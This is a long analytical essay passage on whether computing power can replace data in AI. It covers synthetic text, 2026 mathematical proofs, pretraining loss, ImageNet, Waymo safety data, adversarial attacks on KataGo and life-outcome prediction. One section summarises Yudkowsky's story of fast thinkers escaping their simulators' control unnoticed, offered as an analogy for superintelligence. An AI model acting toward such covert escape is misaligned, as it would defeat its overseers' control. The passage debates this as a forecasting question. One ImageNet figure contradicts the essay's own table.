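Developers also use language models to write training text for other models. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, had a model rewrite web pages in other styles, such as questions and answers, and mixed the results with the originals. Pretraining then reached the same quality about three times faster. The facts came from the original pages, but the styles came from a rewriting model that had learned from far more text, so part of the speedup comes from that model's training data.

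Rogers accepts that such text can improve a model's grasp of form, such as how a summary should look, but thinks it can't supply content. That is true of new facts, such as yesterday's election result, but less clearly true of what follows from known facts. Han and McClelland's fine-tuned models could not reverse the pairs they had learned, but a model that had the whole ranking in its prompt answered almost perfectly. A program could write out such rankings without adding any new facts, and a model might learn much more from them than from the pairs.

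A model trained on another model's text can learn its mistakes. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Rare facts and phrases disappeared first, and eventually the text became nonsense. Other researchers have since found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, but they call its value a crucial question because pretraining progress could stall if the gains are small.

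Mistakes matter less when a verifier can remove them, as in reinforcement learning. Each time the verifier accepts or rejects an attempt, it gives the model information that the model could not get just by producing the attempt.

### Proofs found in 2026

Mathematics has the best verifiers outside games. In a language such as Lean, a proof is a series of small steps, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The program can run indefinitely and needs no data from the world. If computing power can replace data anywhere beyond games, it should do so in mathematics.

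In 2026 AI models produced results that mathematicians had sought for decades. In May The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a Lean version of the proof, which was ready the day after the models found it. Other results include a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November.

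A verifier also helps in the search for mathematical counterexamples. The Jacobian conjecture concerns when certain systems of polynomials can be run backwards, and a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that it fails in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but was unlikely to be found by brute force. A model needs good ideas about where to look, and can then use the check to learn whether an idea worked.

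A little arithmetic shows why both parts are necessary. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, about 46,000 attempts give a 99% chance of solving it. A person might need several lifetimes to make that many attempts, but a large computing cluster might need only days. If the chance is 1 in 10³⁰, even a million times as many attempts would almost certainly fail. Pretraining on human mathematics raises the chance enough on some problems that faster hardware can then make the number of attempts they need.

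The models therefore did not replace human data as completely as AlphaZero did, since they began with much of the mathematics people have written. But that text contained no proof of the local smoothing conjecture, so they went well beyond their data. This is the strongest evidence that computing power can replace further human examples, at least once a model has a good prior and a reliable verifier. Few fields have such a reliable verifier. A programmer's tests can miss errors, and no program can check whether a negotiating strategy will work.

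### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss that provides evidence about language models in general. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the usual loss for next-token prediction. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of current models comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques harness that intelligence. He therefore considers loss the best single measure of progress.

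In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) compared the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a new model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

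A scaling law suggests the opposite, because each further reduction in loss requires more data and parameters than the last. Progress should therefore slow unless developers increase both faster and faster. New web text can't explain the change either, if its supply grows by only 3% a year. OpenAI must have used more computing power, better methods, text it had not used before, or some combination of these. The record doesn't show which, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

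The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the explanation is fairly ordinary. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it began using two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at almost the same time. If that is right, much of the drop was catching up, and the new rate may not last. The fast progress had also lasted less than a year when OpenAI published the record, so the rate is based on only a few models.

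The measurements may be slightly off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss per token. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test sample was small.

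The flat part of the curve may be more informative about replacing data than the steep part. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, yet the later model could do far more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2026) identifies this as a gap in using pretraining loss as a measure, since it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

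Vladimir Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models with downloadable parameters and the same pretraining loss, newer reasoning models improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of recent progress in these models therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Some of it came from attempts that models generated and verifiers checked, but some came from examples that companies bought from human experts, so not all of it counts as computing power replacing data.

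According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. The factors of 8.5 and 12 assume a fixed training method, so these breakthroughs could make both obsolete.

### How much a fast thinker could learn from little evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in *That Alien Message* (2008), an essay in the form of a story. The stars begin to change brightness in patterns that turn out to be pictures from another universe. A new picture arrives about once a decade, so humanity has years to study each one. From a handful of them, people work out the physics of the senders' world. They eventually learn that their universe is a simulation on the senders' computer, and they take control before the senders, who live far more slowly, notice anything wrong.

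Yudkowsky argues that a machine that thought much faster than people would be in the same position as humanity in the story, with a subjective age to think about each second of video. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. If so, experiments would limit it far less than they limit human scientists.

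Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit to how much can be learned from evidence. One bit of data can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But three uncompressed webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain 22 million bits, far more than it would take to write down the laws of physics. Similarly, in the hidden parity problem, about 110 examples are enough to choose among 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers. People fall far short of the best possible use of what they see, so Yudkowsky thinks a better thinker could do much more with the same evidence.

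The blogger titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the frames don't contain the relevant information. Between the first and third frames of an ordinary video, a dropped apple falls about two centimetres. General relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion, or about a fifth of the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. Almost all of the 22 million bits describe things like the apple's colour. A machine could still think of general relativity, but it would have no reason to prefer it to Newton's simpler theory, or to countless others that fit the frames equally well.

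Yudkowsky said only that the machine would consider the theory, so this reply doesn't refute his literal claim. It does weaken the conclusion that experiments would hardly matter. A scientist with a long list of theories needs an observation that distinguishes between them, and thinking can help choose that observation but can't supply its result.

Searching for theories is also a problem. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight, which no real machine can do. If a machine simply tried every program in order of length, running 10,000 times faster would let it reach programs only about 13 bits longer in the same time. A good machine would search more cleverly, as the mathematical results of 2026 show, but its success would then depend on how good its prior was, and current models get their priors from enormous amounts of data.

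The history of general relativity partly supports Yudkowsky. Albert Einstein reached the theory from very little evidence, starting from the fact that all objects fall at the same rate. The theory also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. A faster thinker with the same records might have found the theory decades earlier, and today's records may allow similar discoveries. But many physicists wanted to see whether the Sun bends starlight as Einstein predicted, and faster thinking would not have shortened the wait for the eclipse of May 1919, when astronomers could check.

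## Testing the claim in fields with abundant data

Some fields, such as photographs, driving, the game of Go and family histories, already have more data than anyone could study in a lifetime. If learned systems surpass people wherever data are plentiful, they should do so in all four.

A system that falls short may have seen too few rare cases, its network may be too small for the task, or its inputs may not determine the answer, which makes part of the error irreducible. Faster hardware helps most when the network is too small, because it can run a larger network in the same time. It helps with rare cases only if a simulator can produce them realistically, and it can't help at all if the inputs don't determine the answer.

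### Photographs

Networks trained on ImageNet had 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from, and the usual figure for human error on it, 5.1%, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how two annotators sorted test photographs using 13 example pictures for each of the 1,000 categories. One practised on 500 photographs before labelling 1,500, and the other practised on 100 before labelling 258. Like the programs, they could name five categories per photograph.

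| | First annotator's photographs | Second annotator's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| Error of GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014 | 6.8% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet beat one of the two people and trailed the other by 1.7 percentage points, or about 26 photographs out of 1,500. In February 2015 a Microsoft network got below the second person's error rate of 5.1%, and by December the company had reached 3.6%.

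These networks had outscored a person who had practiced on only 500 photographs, which is little preparation for a test with more than 100 breeds of dog. Untrained annotators most often went wrong because they didn't know the right category existed. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues later trained five people for much longer, and reported in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) that only the newest networks matched the best of them. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, that person was still several points ahead. The people also did as well on newly collected photographs as on the original ones, while every network did worse.

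Many of ImageNet's official labels are wrong, which makes small differences in accuracy hard to interpret. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked all 50,000 photographs in the validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. They found that about 12% had an incorrect label and that 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show objects from several categories, and the official label often depends on which search term found the picture. A network can't work out the search term from a photograph of a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a telephone, so it can't determine the correct label from the photograph alone.

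EVA-02, the most accurate network the team tested, agreed with the old labels 91.33% of the time and with the corrected ones 91.38%. Its score barely rose because it had learned some of the mistakes. The team's figures imply that EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the original label on at least a third of the mislabelled photographs. Training it on more examples with the same kinds of mistakes would only make it repeat them more reliably.

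Wrong labels also distort the tests meant to show what networks still can't do. Developers often build a hard test by keeping the photographs that current networks miss. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied this method to ImageNet with 66 networks. All 66 missed the same 1,892 photographs, and of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 204 of the 1,892 (11%) showed a single, correctly labelled object, and these made up 0.4% of the validation set. ImageNet-Hard, a published test of difficult images, accepted no correct answer for 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet.

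But some of the weakness on unusual images is real. All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested did worse on toys, drawings and other stylised versions of objects. EVA-02 fell by 4 points to 87%, and EfficientNetV2, a network trained only on labelled photographs, fell by 10 points to 79%. General models that handle both text and images, such as GPT-5.4, fell by about 2 points or less, although they were less accurate overall. They had trained on far more varied pictures, which suggests that stylised objects are rare cases and that more varied data would help, but faster hardware alone would not supply that data.

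### Driving

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel says that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 400 miles at 20 miles per hour. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost 700,000 times as many. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driving software, which a person has to supervise.

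Patel also counts the 16 years of physical experience a teenager has before the first lesson, and still finds that the companies needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 20 miles per hour, Tesla's miles took 500 million hours, more than 5,000 times as many, which fits Patel's range. Waymo's driverless miles took only about 145 times as many, but Waymo also learned from supervised driving and billions of simulated miles.

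Crash comparisons measure self-driving systems against the average driver, not a new driver with 20 hours of practice. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year covers 240,000 miles in 20 years. Waymo's cars have driven about 1,100 times that distance, and data from each car helps improve the software they all use.

### Crash rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published an independent study of driverless-car crashes in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police records from the same cities and years. The driverless-car data come from reports that companies must file after a crash. Companies had to report even a scrape during that period, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the study includes only driverless-car crashes that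 a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites another comparison, a study of insurance claims, which do not depend on what people tell the police. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives results from a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, and the company updates its figures on a public web page.

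| Evidence | Driverless miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Peer-reviewed Waymo study | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Waymo's web page | 271.3 million | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries |

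Waymo did much better than human drivers in all four comparisons. Newer cars don't explain the difference, since Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims in the insurance study than people driving recent models with modern safety features. Results vary more by city. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. They found no reduction in Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for a reliable estimate.

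Injuries are harder to compare because many driverless cars are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which covers all companies that file crash reports, someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. Empty seats can't explain why Waymo crashes less often, since an empty car can still crash.

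Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the human rate on the roads in the IIHS study, drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even the 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

The crash types give some idea of why Waymo does better. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. They also had 85% fewer crashes involving no other vehicle. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A computer is none of these, even if it is slow and has learned little. Waymo would therefore keep part of its advantage even if it drove no better than a sober,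 alert person, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

The claim holds for driving in the sense that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the roads where they operate. No one can make this comparison for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Tesla has far more miles than Waymo, but its record with a supervising driver doesn't show how the software would perform without one.

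### Floods and school buses

Waymo's known failures mostly involve unusual situations. In May 2026, it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for standing water on faster roads (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for driving past stopped school buses with flashing lights (The Next Web, 2026).

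A rare case can be hard to fix even after the company knows about it. The Austin school district recorded at least 24 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles in one school year, and Auto Connected Car News' *When a Waymos Dives into a Creek All Robotaxis Get Recalled* (2026) says that they continued after a software update meant to stop them. A person can learn the rule from one sentence in a driving manual, but a driving system also has to recognise the bus from every angle, behind other traffic and in any weather, and no single example covers all these conditions.

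Simulation can supply some of the missing cases. Waymo has a world model that generates what a car's cameras and laser sensors would record, so it can simulate a flood without driving a car into one. Faster hardware allows more of this practice, but as with the Minecraft agent, practice would also train the car on any mistake in the world model, such as deep water that looks like a wet road.

### The computer in the car

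Another possible reason driving takes so much data is that the network has to run on a computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters at four bits each if it held nothing else. A human brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Under the usual scaling laws, a small network needs more data than a large one to reach the same loss, and cannot reach some losses with any amount of data. On this view, the companies collect billions of miles of driving data partly to make up for small networks, and complete reliability may require a bigger computer.

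Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo provide some support for the claim in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained networks of different sizes on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how traffic would move and plan a route through it. The networks improved steadily with size and data, and also drove better in simulation. For the best results, the network had to grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data.

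Waymo's cars already crash less often than human drivers while running networks small enough for an onboard computer, so the argument doesn't show that small networks can't surpass people. It applies better to the remaining failures. A developer could test it by training a large and a small network on the same miles, then comparing them on simulated floods and school buses with no limit on memory. If only the large network stopped, size would be the problem, but if both drove on, the data would be the more likely cause.

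When a network is too small, faster hardware can improve its answers as well as deliver them sooner, and this is one of the clearer cases of that benefit. A self-driving car has to respond within a fraction of a second, so its network can be only as large as its computer can run in that time. A computer that was ten times faster, with memory to match, could run a network about ten times larger without reacting any later. Baniodeh's team also found that running a small network many times and combining its predictions made it competitive with a larger one, up to a point.

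### Go programs that lose to a simple trick

Go should be the easiest test for the claim, because self-play provides unlimited data and the rules determine who wins. KataGo, a program that has learned from tens of millions of games, is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary play.

KataGo nevertheless has a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker first lets KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save those stones, and the capture usually decides the game.

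A research team found this trick by training a second program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not good at Go in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the researchers, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online.

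Yarrow Bouchard guessed that a StarCraft professional would eventually find AlphaStar's weaknesses, and something similar has happened in Go. A person who lost to the ring trick would probably watch for it in the next game, but KataGo's parameters stay fixed during play, so it can lose to the same trick repeatedly.

The attackers won less often when KataGo examined more positions before each move, but they could still beat it when it examined 10 million. AlphaGo Zero examined 1,600, so examining 10 million in the same time would take a computer about 6,000 times as fast. The search uses the network to select moves to examine and to estimate which groups are safe. If the network rates a ring of stones as almost certainly safe, most of the extra search goes elsewhere.

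The usual explanation is that the training data lacked the right cases, since KataGo's opponents were copies of itself and had little reason to play this way. If so, adding examples should help. After KataGo's developer added some, KataGo beat the original attack, but a newly trained attacker won 91% of its games. The developer added more positions in 2024. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another attacker, which used a larger ring, still won 56% of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

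The team tried two more defences. In the first, it trained an attacker and a defender in turn against each other for nine rounds, but a newly trained attacker then beat the defender in 81% of games. In the second, it replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which has no built-in preference for nearby points, and an attacker beat that version in 78% of games.

Missing cases are therefore only part of the problem. The defended programs had seen many rings and still failed on new ones, so they had probably learned particular patterns rather than the general rule that a surrounded ring can die. Perfect rules, a perfect simulator and fast hardware were not enough to produce a Go program without such gaps. The gaps hardly matter for winning ordinary games, but they matter more in a system whose weaknesses people try to find, such as a fraud detector.

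### Predicting how children's lives turn out

In the late 1990s, the Fragile Families study began following about 5,000 children born in large American cities, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Before releasing the age-15 data, sociologists at Princeton used it for a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

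The teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results they couldn't see. The organisers scored them with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

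Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best of 160 teams scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay for food or rent. For the other four outcomes, the best scores were about 0.05. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, since the square root of 0.8 is 0.89.

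For comparison, the organisers used a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better, even though they used thousands more variables and modern machine learning.

Better techniques probably wouldn't have changed much. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they mostly made errors on the same families. When a child's grades were much lower than the child's history suggested, nearly every team failed to predict it.

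### Would more families have helped?

The competition had abundant data on each family but few families, with 12,942 variables and 2,121 training families. An ordinary regression using all the variables would have more unknowns than examples, so the teams had to ignore most variables or shrink their influence.

As a rule of thumb, fitting k coefficients to n examples raises the squared error by roughly k/n of the part that no such model can predict. The four-variable model has perhaps ten coefficients, since some variables have several categories, so the small sample raised its error by about 10/2,121, or 0.5%, and more families would hardly have improved it. A model with all 12,942 variables would need about 1.3 million families to bring the increase down to 1%. More families could therefore help only if those thousands of variables include many predictors too weak to detect in a small sample.

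In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer called life2vec on Danish national registers. The registers cover about six million people and list events such as diagnoses, new jobs and changes of address. The team treated each life as a text, with events in place of words. One task was to predict who among people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In a test group where half had died, life2vec predicted correctly about 78% of the time, and it scored 11% better than the best alternative on the team's main measure.

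Data on far more people and a better network therefore gave a real but modest improvement. The 78% is also less impressive outside the test group, where few people of that age die. Suppose 1.5% of them die within four years, and the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who live. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag 1,170 of the 1,500 who die but also about 21,700 who survive, so only about one in twenty of the people it flagged would die.

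The Danish study shows that records on millions of people can still leave much unpredicted. It doesn't show how well models would do if the Fragile Families study covered a million families, because it predicted death rather than school grades and used register data, which contain no interviews with parents.

To learn why life outcomes are hard to predict, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families, including some whose outcomes had surprised the teams. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) distinguishes errors caused by too few examples from errors that would remain even with unlimited examples. Some of the remaining errors occur because a survey omitted something important, such as a neighbour who helps with homework. Others occur because an important event happened after the data used for prediction were collected. The researchers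 conclude that life outcomes should often be expected to be unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex methods.

People may be no better at such predictions. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online volunteers short descriptions of defendants and asked who would be arrested again within two years. The volunteers were right 62% of the time on average, and 67% when the researchers combined their votes. A commercial program used by American courts was right 65% of the time, and a formula using only age and number of past convictions was right 67% of the time. Later experiments found that algorithms do have an advantage when people get no feedback on their guesses, but a system that surpasses people at these predictions can still often be wrong.

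Most of the error in the Fragile Families Challenge probably comes from trying to predict outcomes that the data don't determine, and some from the small number of families. A faster computer could have tried more models on the same records, but 160 teams had already tried many. New survey questions might reveal a helpful neighbour, but they could not reveal that a parent would lose a job when the child was 12, because the teams' data stopped at age 9.

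## Fields where evidence arrives slowly, and what forecasts assume

The Fragile Families researchers needed 15 years to collect their data because the children had to turn 15. Researchers in many other fields also have to wait. A cancer trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, and a wheat breeder can't see how a new variety does in the field until the harvest. A robot that decides what to do in a microsecond still needs a second or two to carry a full cup across a table without spilling it.

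### A project that is mostly waiting

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and the researchers spend two of them thinking and eight waiting for results. If a machine did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take eight years, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

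1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how much a whole project speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If thinking takes up a fraction f = 0.2 of a project's time, a machine that thinks ten times faster than a person makes the project 1.22 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise that only to 1.25, so further gains in thinking speed hardly matter for such a project.

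According to *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, the technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly thinks faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. The guide applies similar arithmetic to Google. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, making search 10% faster saves 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

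### What limits a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to do research in biology, accepts much of this. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that would still limit what these copies could achieve:

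- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
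- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Even so, Amodei expects such a system to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would achieve in 50 to 100. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries depend more on ingenuity than on long experiments. For example, in the 1980s scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks most of these discoveries are independent, which would let many copies of the system work on them at once.

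He is very sceptical about getting 100 years of progress in one year. Some experiments have to follow others, and scientists can't get them all right the first time.

### Can better experiments shorten the wait?

Even a machine that thinks instantly could finish the ten-year project in one year only if the waiting fell from eight years to one. A tenfold speedup would therefore depend mostly on reducing the waiting, which researchers might do by running experiments in parallel or choosing them better.

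Parallel experiments help a lot at first. Suppose researchers want to find the smallest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses, and each test takes a year and shows whether one dose works. If they run one test at a time, each result halves the range, so they need ten years. If they run nine tests at once, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so they need three years.

| Tests run at the same time | Years | Total tests |
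|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Going from ten years to three takes only 17 extra tests, but going from two years to one takes 937. Parallel testing also requires researchers to know the options in advance. They can't include a drug that they would think of only after seeing the first results.

Better drugs can also shorten trials. Amodei points out that many trials are huge because the drugs barely work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers the death rate from 50% to 45%, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug lowers it to 10%, about 20 per group are enough, and doctors can recruit them much sooner. But a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow patients for five years, however few it enrolls.

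Amodei cites the COVID vaccines, approved in nine months, as an example of fast approval, and he thinks two months would have been possible. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, so faster thinking could have saved hardly any time on the design. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. The company spent most of the year on manufacturing and testing, and the last trial had to continue until enough volunteers caught the virus. However, the design took only two days because scientists had already spent years studying mRNA and related viruses. Amodei notes that a lack of support had delayed the early work on mRNA, so smarter decisions then might have saved much more time than faster decisions in 2020.

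New methods can also shorten the wait. Plant scientists now grow up to six generations of wheat a year, instead of one or two, by keeping the lamps on for 22 hours a day. This helps breeders produce new varieties sooner, but they still have to wait for a dry summer to find out how a variety copes with one.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

In AI research, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how much waiting researchers can avoid by choosing experiments well. It gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and adapting trained models. Participants described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the result, so programming skill made little difference. Each participant had 40 hours of computing time on a single graphics processor and could run only one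 experiment at a time.

The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt on each as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that the expert reached after 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small.

This supports Amodei's reply, but a factor of 2.3 is far too small for a tenfold speedup. It would cut the ten-year project's eight years of waiting to three and a half. If thinking were also instant, the project would be 2.9 times as fast.

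The factor may grow, since the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores after all 40 hours have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach a good result is therefore increasing faster than their ability to improve on it.

The tasks also suited fast learners, because scoring usually took less than ten minutes and participants could check their progress against a clear measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its efficiency fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. They also chose the problems for participants, although choosing a problem worth solving is a large part of research. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither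 did any of the experts' submissions.

Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, a weakness that would matter more in a slow field. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. When an experiment takes an hour, following up a false lead wastes an afternoon, but when it takes a year, a false lead could waste several years.

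Thinking can replace an experiment if a researcher can predict the result reliably. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that chance makes unavoidable. They also had Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include no improvement. The models were making predictions in a field with many published experiments, and in each case they had the results of earlier runs. A biologist testing the first drug of a new kind would have much less evidence to predict from.

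### Fifty years of protein structures

Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 its predictions for most proteins in an international competition were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Amodei calls it a narrow tool but sees it as a proof of principle for AI in biology, because it did much better than physical models that had been carefully designed over decades.

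AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. Scientists usually found each structure by growing crystals of the protein and scattering X-rays off them, which could take months or years. DeepMind trained the network in a few weeks. A computer a thousand times faster would have shortened the training, but not the five decades people spent collecting the structures.

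The network also trained on its own most confident predictions for about 350,000 other proteins, so computing power helped add somewhat to the training data. Once trained, it worked very quickly, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. At the 2020 rate of roughly 14,000 new structures a year, laboratories would have needed about 14,000 years to cover as many.

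AlphaFold supports the claim that a learned system can surpass people where enough data exists. It also shows how fast hardware can make slow experiments more valuable after they are finished. But a doctor can't tell from a protein's shape whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures, and no archive holds that many comparable drug trials.

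### Robots and the shortage of demonstrations

Robotics has no archive as complete as the Protein Data Bank. Developers often collect training data by recording robots that people control remotely. A faster computer doesn't speed up this collection, because each robot still produces one hour of recordings per hour.

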